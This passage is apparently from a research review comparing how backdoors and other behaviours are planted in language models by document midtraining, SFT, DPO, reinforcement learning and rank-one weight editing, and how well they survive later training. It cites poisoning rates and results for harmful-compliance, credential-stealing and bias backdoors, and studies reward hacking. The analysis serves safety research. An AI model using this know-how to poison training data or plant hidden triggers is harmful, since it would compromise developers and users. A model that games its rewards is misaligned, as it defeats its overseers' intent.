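At 250 documents, the ASR was zero in all five runs. These covered all three model sizes with the ordinary string and the two smaller sizes with the rare string. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish payload in models of up to 13 billion parameters with the same number of documents, but their documents were about eight times as long, and they tested for the payload straight after pretraining. An exact command may need more examples than gibberish does, or 250 documents may plant something that later training removes. The agents' results don't show which explanation is right, because the ASR after pretraining was close to zero even in most of the runs where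 the backdoor later appeared.

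## Synthetic documents before demonstrations: a side-by-side test

In the command-line agents, documents that stated a rule produced a much stronger backdoor than example conversations did, but both were pretraining data. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy came closer to comparing documents with SFT. They compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one that had learned a behaviour from SFT alone and one that had midtraining on synthetic documents before SFT. After both went through the same further SFT on harmless data, the midtrained version kept much more of the behaviour.

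The behaviour wasn't a backdoor. It had no trigger, and it was one that developers might want a model to have.

### The two models

Chloe Li and colleagues made and released both models for their 2026 work on Model Spec Midtraining. According to de la Fuente and Conmy, the model was meant to answer in line with a written philosophy centred on impermanence. Claude Opus wrote reasoning and answers that applied this philosophy to a range of prompts, and Qwen was trained to reproduce them using SFT.

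A model that accepts impermanence should be less inclined to misbehave in its own interest. De la Fuente and Conmy therefore measured how often each model misbehaved this way in two sets of fictional scenarios, labelled murder and exfiltration. The misbehaviour score is the average of the two rates, and a lower score indicates a stronger planted behaviour. The original Qwen model scored about 40% to 46%, depending on the evaluation session.

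For the later training, the researchers used generic instructions with answers from Qwen itself, to protect the model's capability. They trained both models on this data with LoRA and measured the score at several points during training.

### How much of the behaviour was lost

The original model already behaves well in more than half of the scenarios, so the planted behaviour is the gap between its score and the trained model's. The measure is how much of that gap disappears:

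share lost = (score now − score after insertion) / (original model's score − score after insertion)

A share of 0 means that the behaviour is as strong as it was after insertion, and a share of 1 means that it has returned to its level before insertion. At their worst points, the SFT-only model had lost 88% of the gap and the midtrained model had lost 39%.

The table applies these percentages to example scores. The starting scores are close to those from a separate evaluation, but scores drift between sessions, so the results are only illustrative.

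| | SFT only | Midtraining, then SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's score | 44% | 44% |
| Score after insertion | 12% | 4% |
| Gap | 32 points | 40 points |
| Share lost at the worst point | 88% | 39% |
| Rise in score | 28 points | 16 points |
| Score at the worst point | 40% | 20% |

The percentages slightly exaggerate the difference because the midtrained model starts with a larger gap. A rise of 16 points would be half of the SFT-only model's gap but only 40% of the midtrained model's. But in this example, the SFT-only model also rose by far more points, so the unequal starting gaps can't explain most of the difference.

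Sampling error can't explain it either. Each rate comes from 300 responses, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about four points. But this margin doesn't include variation between training runs, and each model was trained only once. De la Fuente and Conmy treat the result as good evidence of the effect's direction, but not as a precise estimate of its size.

### Other explanations for the difference

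The most important problem is that the midtrained model was trained on the documents as well as the demonstrations, so its behaviour may have lasted longer because it had more training overall, not because that training used documents. Giving the SFT-only model an equal amount of extra training on demonstrations would help separate these explanations. A third model trained only on the documents would show how durable their effect is without SFT.

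The SFT-only model may also be unusually weak. In the separate evaluation, it misbehaved in 20.0% of exfiltration scenarios, while the midtrained model never did. The midtrained model was slightly worse on murder, at 8.7% against 4.7%. When de la Fuente and Conmy repeated the SFT without midtraining, their models misbehaved in less than 2% of exfiltration scenarios, so the released model's high rate isn't typical of SFT. A behaviour that starts weaker may also be easier to erode, as Zhan and colleagues found for backdoors of different strengths.

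The models also differed in how much SFT had damaged them. The SFT-only model scored 46.0% on GPQA Diamond and the midtrained one 56.6%, compared with about 70% for the original. The later training raised these scores while it weakened the behaviour. If it mainly returned the models to Qwen's usual way of answering, the SFT-only model would have had to change more.

Even if midtraining is responsible, a backdoor might respond differently. The planted philosophy was meant to affect answers to all sorts of prompts, so ordinary Qwen answers to generic prompts partly contradict it. Those answers don't contradict a payload that appears only after a trigger, so pirate training is the closer comparison.

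### When the harmless data goes in

Harmless data had a very different effect when de la Fuente and Conmy used it during insertion. They trained on a mix of 2,956 generic examples answered by Qwen and 9,963 of the Claude-written demonstrations. In another experiment, they trained on the generic examples only after the behaviour was in place.

| Generic examples | GPQA Diamond | Misbehaviour score |
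|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | about 2% |
| Mixed in from the start | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Added afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |

Both schedules restored capability, but adding the examples after the demonstrations removed essentially all of the behaviour. A likely reason is that the demonstrations in the mixed run kept correcting any drift away from the behaviour, so training had to find weights that fitted both kinds of data. In the sequential run, nothing in the data supported the behaviour once the demonstrations stopped.

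The mixed result is an average over three runs, while the result for the other schedule comes from an older experiment that started from a different model. The paper also gives two murder rates for that experiment, 35% and 48%. The mixed model's 5.4% is clearly lower than either, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The mixed score doesn't measure survival, because no later training followed. In separate runs with later training, the behaviour survived better after mixed training than after SFT on the demonstrations alone. How well it survived also depended on which generic prompts were in the mixture.

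*LoRA and full fine-tuning*

The behaviour's survival depended little on whether LoRA or full fine-tuning had planted it, and more on the method of later training. Continuing to train the original LoRA eroded the behaviour more than merging it into the model and training a new one, plausibly because continued training directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour, whereas a new LoRA can only counteract them. Full fine-tuning also eroded the behaviour less than continued LoRA training did, but its learning rate was a tenth of the LoRA rate, which could account for the difference. Most of these comparisons are based on single runs.

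### Survival through longer training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose fewer misaligned actions after SFT and DPO. Tice and colleagues then trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where SFT and DPO had left them and did not return to their levels at the end of pretraining.

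This looks more durable than either Qwen model's behaviour, but the rates were also stable in the models that had read no synthetic documents. Training on multiple-choice questions and code may have little influence on these choices, regardless of how the model learned to make them. The experiment didn't include a model that had learned the same good behaviour from SFT, so we can't tell whether the documents mattered.

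Fine-tuning on different data did overcome the effect of the documents. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI, and no pretraining mixture gave consistent protection.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same kind of documents in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team midtrained one version on 340 million tokens about AI systems behaving well and another on as many about AI systems behaving badly. A third version had no such midtraining. All three then had SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

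On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in Tice and colleagues' models. On most chat tests, the two midtrained versions scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

The chat results suggest that training on documents about AI misbehaviour helped whether or not the AI in them behaved well. OpenAI's explanation is similar: the documents made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. OpenAI also reports that the documents' effects tended to disappear with reasoning training. But a weak effect on realistic tests could also mean that the effects never generalised to those situations, so later training had nothing to remove.

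### A few contrary examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* shows that a small amount of contrary data can override what a model learned from documents. The team invented a job in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, followed by 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction data.

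The last stage was SFT on 8,192 examples of the job in which both approaches gave the same answer. In later tests on cases where the answers differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the SFT but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which only the cheapest crew was correct. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time.

Comparing 164 examples with 190 million tokens is a little misleading, because those 164 were the only SFT examples that indicated which approach to take, and the other 98% of the data fitted either one. Still, the planted preference had lasted through 100 million tokens of unrelated instruction data. Pythia's German backdoor also faded much faster under targeted examples than under ordinary text.

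The preference also had less influence when reinforcement learning replaced the final SFT. In a smaller model, midtraining on the charter made the model follow it 34 percentage points more often with SFT, but only 8 points more often with GRPO when the model answered without written reasoning. By contrast, GRPO had left strong backdoors in coding and customer-service agents almost unchanged. This difference may be because every dispatch task involved the planted preference, whereas the agents' training tasks never contained the trigger.

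Training on the contrary examples changed the model's choices, but it could still describe the charter and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit.

### Shallow beliefs

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar mismatch between what a model says and how it responds to later training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning can start misbehaving in unrelated situations. They tested whether documents could prevent this wider misbehavior by presenting reward hacking as acceptable, on the grounds that it helps developers find and fix flaws.

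They trained Llama-3.3-70B with a LoRA on about 56,000 such documents, mixed with ordinary pretraining text. The model endorsed the idea when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it when challenged. It also judged its own reward hacking more favourably. By these tests, many adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the documents had planted a belief.

The next stage was GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded the model for cheating. The documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Four runs with the documents that learned to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without them. Telling the original model during GRPO that cheating was acceptable kept its misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

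Some of the extra misalignment was present before GRPO, because training on the documents had already raised misalignment on one of the three evaluations. The difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that evaluation.

The model still endorsed reward hacking, so later training hadn't erased that belief, but the belief didn't control what else the model learned from being rewarded for reward hacking. A second set of documents did have the intended effect. These described reward hackers as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge an action by its results. After GRPO, the model trained on these documents gave such answers considerably more often, while GRPO without the documents made little difference.

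Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association that shapes later learning, but do not easily override one the model already has. They acknowledge that they tested only one model in one training environment, and that more documents or full fine-tuning might work better. The distinction between creating and overriding an association is also imprecise, since linking reward hacking with good behaviour is itself a new association.

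If the distinction holds, documents should work relatively well for planting backdoors with an arbitrary trigger, because the model has no existing association to override. That would fit the command-line agents, where the rule stated in documents still affected behaviour after SFT, DPO and GRPO. But even if tests showed that those agents believe the rule, that wouldn't be enough to predict how long the backdoor will last. Jose and Stastny's model passed a wide range of belief tests, but its answers didn't indicate what reinforcement learning would do.

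## Preference training and reinforcement learning as ways of planting behaviour

Documents and demonstrations contain the behaviour they teach, so a model can learn a payload from them even if it would never have produced it otherwise. Reinforcement learning only changes the probability of responses the model already gives, so the model must produce the payload itself during training before a reward can reinforce it.

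### Why the payload has to come first

The losses for SFT and for policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, look almost the same when Shenfeld and colleagues write them side by side:

L_SFT = −E[ log P(y | x) ], with y taken from the dataset

L_RL = −E[ A(x, y) × log P(y | x) ], with y written by the model

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and A is the advantage, which is positive when the response's reward is higher than the model's average reward for that prompt.

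The difference in who writes y matters most when the payload is rare. Suppose a single number z controls the probability p of the payload on a triggered prompt, with p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and the reward is 1 for the payload and 0 for anything else. On average, one update raises z in proportion to

SFT on the payload: 1 − p

Reinforcement learning: p(1 − p)

The extra factor of p is the probability that the model produces the payload. The reinforcement learning gradient is therefore half as large as the SFT gradient when p is 0.5, and a thousandth as large when p is 0.001.

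GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which gives a rare success more weight but can't produce one. If all eight attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the probability p that an attempt contains the payload is 0.001, only 0.8% of groups contain it, compared with 83% when p is 0.2. When exactly one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4 each, so the payload can spread quickly once it has appeared.

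Someone who wants to plant a rare payload this way usually has to demonstrate it first with SFT or reward responses that get partway there. They can also choose a payload the model already produces occasionally.

The same process explains reward hacking. In Jose and Stastny's coding problems, incorrect tests rewarded cheating, so training made the model more likely to cheat. This behaviour wasn't a backdoor because it had no planted trigger, but it did depend on the model first finding the cheat.

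### What DPO does instead

People often group DPO with reinforcement learning because both use preferences, but a model makes no attempts during DPO and nothing scores its output. The dataset supplies a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ for each prompt, and the loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log( P(y₊|x) / P_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( P(y₋|x) / P_ref(y₋|x) ) ] )

P_ref is the model before DPO, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO can teach the payload to a model that would never have written it, because the payload can be one of the supplied responses.

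However, the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. If training cuts the preferred response's probability from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected response's from 1% to 0.01%, the loss falls even though the preferred response has become less likely.

Wang and colleagues used DPO to plant demographic biases in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered medical questions. One bias made the model choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and another made it choose low doses for Asian patients. They added a term to DPO that trained the model to copy the preferred answer, as SFT would. Without that term, the average rate of the planted behaviour fell from 63% to 17% for the age bias and from 65% to 17% for the race bias. At higher learning rates, the models often repeated one token or stopped after a few words, while at lower rates they stayed coherent but didn't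 learn the bias.

So the DPO recipe that worked was partly SFT, which makes it harder to credit preference training alone for differences between the two.

### Poisoning one stage or two

DPO's ability to supply the payload may explain the main result that Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor during SFT, during the later preference stage, or during both. The trigger was a fixed phrase in ordinary English, and the payload was compliance with harmful requests. They used three Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

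The supervised fine-tuning data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%, and the model almost never complied with harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The preference stage used public harmlessness data, poisoned by swapping the preferred and rejected responses for triggered prompts.

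That stage was either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. In PPO, a separate reward model learns from the preference pairs to score responses, and the language model then learns from the scores its own responses receive.

DPO and PPO on clean data both brought the attack success rate of the SFT-planted backdoor close to zero in every model. Poisoning the DPO data as well led to a very different outcome, as these results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model show.

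| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Pairs poisoned in DPO | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poison between the two stages works better than putting it all in one. But they measure that amount by adding percentages of two different datasets, so equal totals can mean different numbers of poisoned examples. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is also only 18 prompts if the test used the usual set of 250. The table does show that poisoned preference pairs alone can plant the backdoor.

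PPO was much harder to exploit. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own, but combined with the SFT poison, it left a working backdoor in the larger models. The team describe the smallest model as entirely resistant.

This is roughly what the p(1 − p) factor predicts. A model with clean SFT refuses nearly every harmful request, so it rarely produces a compliant response for even a corrupted reward model to reward. A model with the SFT backdoor already complies when the trigger is present, and the reward can maintain that behaviour. DPO doesn't need the model to comply beforehand. Sanderson and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the poisoned reward model may instead have learned too weak a preference for compliance. Using it to score a fixed set of harmful and harmless responses would help distinguish the two explanations.

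#### Was the SFT backdoor still there?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training only deactivated the SFT backdoor, because the attack success rate was high when the preference data were poisoned too. I don't think that follows. The clean and poisoned runs both started from the SFT model, in which the backdoor was intact, so neither run revived a deactivated backdoor. The result shows that poisoned pairs can prevent DPO from removing a backdoor, but not whether clean DPO removes it or only deactivates it.

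Their three-stage experiment comes closer to testing this. They planted the backdoor with SFT, ran clean DPO, then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor largely failed to return, even though the reward model rewarded it. This is some evidence that the backdoor was removed, but PPO can only strengthen compliance that appears in the model's sampled responses, so a backdoor that was merely masked might also have failed to return. Training on unrelated data, as in the pirate experiments, would be a better check.

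Another experiment did find a possible trace of the SFT backdoor after DPO. The team gave the SFT and DPO backdoors different triggers in the Llama model and used a clean reward model to score its replies to harmful requests, where a lower score meant a more harmful reply. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger, so the SFT trigger evidently still had some effect. However, the model might have partly generalised from one trigger phrase to the other. Running the same test on a model trained with clean SFT data would show how much of the difference this explains.

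*Why clean preference training worked so well here*

The result seems odd because the backdoors in the coding and customer-service agents survived clean GRPO. It also contrasts with *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors that inserted vulnerable code remained active after PPO safety training, as Zhan and colleagues note.

The payload is the most likely reason. Safety training worked directly against a jailbreak payload, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiment. Preference data about harmlessness has much less bearing on whether code should contain a vulnerability, and the agents' GRPO tasks were unrelated to their payloads.

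PPO also penalised the model for moving away from its starting point, which contained the backdoor. The penalty did not preserve the backdoor, probably because it applied only to the training prompts. Those prompts did not contain the trigger, so the model could change its triggered behaviour without incurring the penalty.

The three-stage experiment doesn't establish that DPO plants a more durable backdoor than SFT. The DPO-planted backdoor was still clearly visible late in PPO, and the SFT-planted one was not. But the SFT backdoor went through a clean DPO stage before PPO, while the DPO backdoor went straight into PPO with a reward model poisoned in its favour. Sanderson and colleagues never put a DPO-planted backdoor through clean later training, so its durability is unknown.

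### A backdoor planted by checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no reward model to poison, because a program does the scoring. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) still planted a backdoor during GRPO by adding poisoned prompts, without changing the program. The payload was again compliance with harmful requests. They used 200 poisoned samples, about 2% of the data, in training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or coding problems.

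RLVR with the poisoned samples raised the attack success rate from 9–25% to 61–76% across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The same training without those samples left it at 11–26%, so ordinary RLVR wasn't responsible for the rise. A prompt counted as a success if any of eight attempts succeeded.

The starting rates show that the models already produced the payload sometimes, so reinforcement learning had something to amplify. An exact command or an arbitrary fixed sentence would rarely turn up by chance, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they have only planted this general kind of jailbreak. They also used an unusual trigger, a long block of instructions instead of a short cue.

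They didn't test whether the backdoor survives ordinary later training, but they did give SFT-planted and RLVR-planted backdoors the same short clean-up, called CROW. CROW fine-tunes a LoRA on 100 clean examples while slightly disturbing the model's input, and trains the layers to keep their internal states consistent.

| Measure, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model | Original | SFT, 200 samples | RLVR, 200 samples |
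|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on familiar kinds of request | 13.9% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| ASR on harmful agent and coding tasks | 21.7% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| Average on general benchmarks | 45.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| ASR after CROW | 13.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

The SFT backdoor's rate fell to about ten points above the original model's, while the RLVR backdoor barely weakened. Guo and colleagues say this is because reinforcement learning changes how the model makes decisions, whereas SFT creates a superficial association that a defence can find and remove.

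I would be cautious about that explanation because the triggers were so different. The SFT trigger was a single made-up word, which could easily produce the kind of abrupt internal change that CROW suppresses. A long set of instructions in normal language may not produce such a change, whatever the insertion method. The instructions could also cause some of the behaviour themselves, since the model needs to follow them as well as recognise them.

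The training also differed, as SFT used a LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0002 and RLVR used a learning rate of 0.000001. CROW is a purpose-built defence, so its result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Giving the SFT model the same long trigger would be a simple way to find out how much of the gap comes from the insertion method.

Supervised fine-tuning planted the backdoor more efficiently than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). With 50 samples, it reached an attack success rate of 67.4% on familiar requests, about the same as RLVR with 200. Reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model was the least effective of the three methods, which is consistent with Sanderson and colleagues' experience with PPO.

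### Does reinforcement learning plant behaviour more shallowly?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than SFT does for the same performance on a new task. This is the starting point for one argument that reinforcement learning plants behaviour shallowly. If planting barely changes the model, later training might have little to undo. The behaviour might also be harder to notice, because everything else about the model stays normal.

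Their theory explains why the movement is small. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 60%, B with 30% and C with 10%, and both B and C are correct. Keeping only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, gives 75% B and 25% C. Of all the ways to be always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original probabilities:

0.75 × ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.10) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

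A model trained to always answer C is just as correct, but its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the nearest correct solution, while SFT moves the model toward whatever answers are in the dataset.

This advantage depends on several answers being acceptable. If the payload is one exact command, SFT and reinforcement learning must produce the same behaviour on triggered prompts if they succeed, though they could still differ in how much they disturb the model's other responses. For a broad payload, such as complying with harmful requests, reinforcement learning can favour whatever form of compliance the model would have used anyway. The argument therefore applies much better to Guo and colleagues' backdoor than to the credential-stealing command in the coding agents.

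It also doesn't necessarily extend to DPO. Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO with three other methods on science questions. One trained the model only on its own correct answers and behaved much like GRPO. Another, SimPO, learns from fixed pairs of responses, as DPO does, and behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own output seems to matter more than having bad examples to avoid.

Yet Wang and colleagues found that DPO kept their medical models closer to the original than SFT did. Among models that had learned the bias, those trained with DPO kept 88% to 99% of the original's medical accuracy, depending on the bias, compared with 74% to 89% for SFT. These figures measure capability, not KL divergence, so they don't directly contradict the SimPO result. The learning rates were also mostly higher for SFT, and ten times higher for two of the three biases, which could explain some of the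 lost accuracy.

Wang and colleagues suspected that DPO's comparison with the original model kept the trained model close to it. They tested this by adding a KL penalty to SFT, which changed medical accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points of the original's score. With only one to three successful SFT models in each comparison, they could have missed a modest benefit, but the penalty clearly didn't reproduce DPO's advantage.

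#### Closer doesn't always mean less visible

Staying close to the original model had no consistent effect on how easy the biases were to see. Wang and colleagues used a tool that reads words out of a model's internal activations and counted how many related to the planted bias. Gender-bias models with better chat quality showed fewer of these words (correlation −0.40), but race-bias models with higher medical accuracy showed more (correlation 0.49).

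In an older set of 19 small models with harmless quirks, a similar tool worked better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Damage to a model may be easy to detect and still make it harder to find what somebody planted there.

#### Small changes could last longer

I am not convinced that a smaller change must be easier to remove. The research on forgetting measures how much old ability a model loses while it learns something new. It doesn't measure how long the new behaviour then lasts, which depends on what the later training changes.

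A behaviour planted in the model's own style might last longer than one learned from another model's writing. Later training on ordinary answers would probably change that style little, whereas a behaviour learned from another model could disappear as the model returns to its usual way of responding. This may have happened to the SFT-only Qwen model.

The distance the weights move is also a poor guide to forgetting. In a toy image-classification task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. They also found that reinforcement learning's updates appeared sparse because low-precision numbers can round away very small changes. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

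In their merging experiment, Wang and colleagues took one DPO-trained model with the age bias and scaled its LoRA down towards the original model. At 80% of full strength, the bias was as common as before. It fell below their 60% threshold only when they scaled the LoRA to 60% of its full strength or less. So a planted behaviour can survive a substantial move back towards the original model, at least if the weights move in a straight line. Later training won't follow that line, and they didn't report the same test for SFT.

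None of these studies used both SFT and reinforcement learning to plant a backdoor with the same trigger and payload, then gave both versions the same later training. In the closest comparison, which used CROW, the backdoor planted by reinforcement learning appeared more durable, but the difference in triggers alone could explain that.

A fair test would match the two backdoors in strength as well as attack success rate, and could include a third version planted by supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts.

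## Direct weight editing

Planting a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly requires neither a large poisoned dataset nor a model that already produces the payload. Researchers developed this technique to correct individual facts in language models without retraining them. A backdoor planted this way survived clean fine-tuning almost intact in two older models, but facts edited the same way often fade during fine-tuning.

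### How a rank-one edit works

Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats the second matrix, W, as a memory. The first matrix helps turn the context into a key vector k, and W maps k to a value vector v = Wk. For the input "The Louvre is in", the key represents the Louvre and the value makes "Paris" a likely next word.

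The paper's method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one such association. It takes the input to W at the last token of the subject as the key k\*. Gradient descent then finds a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer when v\* replaces the output of W (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, 2024). This step optimises only the vector v\* and does not change the weights.

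The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs everything else as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The columns of K are other keys, and the columns of V are the values that W currently returns for them. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C = KKᵀ records which directions the other keys use. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) notes that ROME estimates C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The change is one column multiplied by one row, so its rank is one. It has the same form as a LoRA of rank one, but a formula sets its numbers instead of training.

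In a two-dimensional example, suppose the first entry of a value supports "Paris" and the second supports "Lyon". The Louvre has the key (1, 0), and the Pompidou Centre, another Paris museum, has the similar key (1, 1). If W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), it returns (1, 0) for both keys, so the model places both museums in Paris. The aim is to move the Louvre to Lyon while keeping the Pompidou Centre in Paris, so v\* = (0, 1) for the Louvre.

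With these two keys, C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). So C⁻¹k\* is (1, −1), and its inner product with k\* is 1. Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the change to W has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding it gives

Ŵ = rows (0, 1) and (1, −1)

The new matrix returns (0, 1), the vector for Lyon, for the Louvre and still returns (1, 0) for the Pompidou Centre. Without C, the simplest rank-one change would have used k\* as the row and associated both museums with Lyon.

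The protection covers only keys that C represents. The output for a third museum with the key (2, 1) would change from (2, 0) to (1, 1), a tie between the two cities. A real model stores far more associations than its keys have dimensions, so the formula can keep the total disturbance small but can't prevent it.

### BadEdit before and after clean fine-tuning

Tampering with a model's weights before someone else fine-tunes it predates direct editing. In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig described weight poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning a pretrained model on data that pairs a trigger with wrong labels, then passes the model on. In *BadEdit* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues were the first to plant a backdoor in a large language model by editing its weights directly instead of training it.

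A trigger is harder to edit in than a fact, because it can appear in any text and the surrounding words change its key. BadEdit therefore used several key-value pairs, derived from 15 examples containing the trigger. It combined these with edits from clean versions of the examples to protect the model's normal behaviour. Editing GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, took two minutes and changed about 2% of the weights.

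The researchers planted four backdoors in GPT2-XL and four in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The trigger was a rare, meaningless word. The payloads were a fixed label for film reviews, a fixed topic for news stories, a fixed wrong answer about a person's native language, and a negative opinion about whatever the user asked about. They then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data for three passes, using the full labelled training sets for reviews and news, and Alpaca for the other two tasks.

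For comparison, they planted the same backdoors in two other ways: ordinary fine-tuning on the same small dataset, and fine-tuning with an extra loss term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a clean model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the clean training.

| Model and task | Edited | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, outputs kept close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, reviews | 100% → 100% | 73.65% → 22.17% | 54.68% → 29.26% |
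| GPT2-XL, news | 99.95% → 99.91% | 30.77% → 3.49% | 84.84% → 34.71% |
| GPT2-XL, native language | 99.84% → 99.92% | 66.64% → 0% | 91.57% → 50.60% |
| GPT2-XL, opinions | 96.40% → 82.50% | 98.05% → 14.42% | 88.54% → 19.29% |
| GPT-J, reviews | 100% → 89.34% | 95.02% → 0% | 90.13% → 43.71% |
| GPT-J, news | 100% → 85.13% | 0% → 0% | 86.88% → 17.96% |
| GPT-J, native language | 99.97% → 99.85% | 41.77% → 0% | 88.46% → 37.59% |
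| GPT-J, opinions | 96.92% → 84.39% | 95.46% → 11.46% | 96.15% → 13.71% |

Retention for the edited backdoors is between 0.85 and 1.00. Gentle training doesn't explain this, at least for the film reviews. GPT2-XL gets about 6,300 updates from three passes through 67,349 reviews in batches of 32. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate of 0.00002 gives about 0.13, close to the 0.15 for the clean SFT that removed most of the backdoor from the coding agents. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks are very different.

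The table compares insertion methods directly, with the same trigger, payload and later training, which the other studies don't do, but the poor quality of the fine-tuned backdoors weakens the comparison. Fifteen examples and their clean counterparts are very little data for ordinary fine-tuning, and the team suspects that it overfitted them. After ordinary fine-tuning to plant the opinion backdoor, GPT-J changed the sentiment of its answer on 73% of topics even without the trigger. Ordinary Alpaca answers directly contradict that behaviour, so it is unsurprising that Alpaca training removed it.

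The team planted more effective backdoors by fine-tuning when they used the full training set and poisoned half of it, which gave an ASR over 99% on both reviews and news. Those are the models to compare with the edited ones, but the paper reports their ASR only at insertion, not after later training.

### Weak insertion in newer models

A different team, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), tried the same method on newer models in their benchmark *BackdoorLLM*, and it worked much less well. The table shows how often each model produced the payload without and with the trigger when the prompt contained no worked examples.

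| Model | Reviews | News | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 58.9% / 99.5% | 27.5% / 98.6% | 38.2% / 90.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.0% / 88.6% | 34.1% / 85.9% | 45.5% / 40.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.1% / 60.7% | 31.7% / 57.0% | 44.3% / 50.8% |

The first figure in each pair matters because a model choosing between two labels will give the attacker's label about half the time even without the trigger. On film reviews, the trigger raised that rate by 41 percentage points in GPT-2 but only 13 in Llama 3. On opinions, it made no useful difference in either Llama model.

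BackdoorLLM concludes that larger and instruction-tuned models resist editing better, and suggests that larger models have more redundant parameters. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since BadEdit reached an ASR of at least 91% on all four tasks in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Instruction tuning or the settings might account for the difference. BackdoorLLM kept BadEdit's original settings, including the choice of layers, while BadEdit chose the layers separately for each model.

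A third team, Li and colleagues, repeated the attack in their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security and got even weaker results, with attack success rates between 0% and 40%. They used three base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which were smaller than GPT-J and had no instruction tuning. They suggest the attack was weaker because newer models are deeper, so later layers dilute an edit made to only two layers. But their deepest model had 36 layers, fewer than GPT2-XL's 48.

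The measurements are also questionable. The attack success rate counted only items that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, and one model's accuracy on film reviews was 49.9%, no better than guessing. So it is unclear why the method works much worse on newer models.

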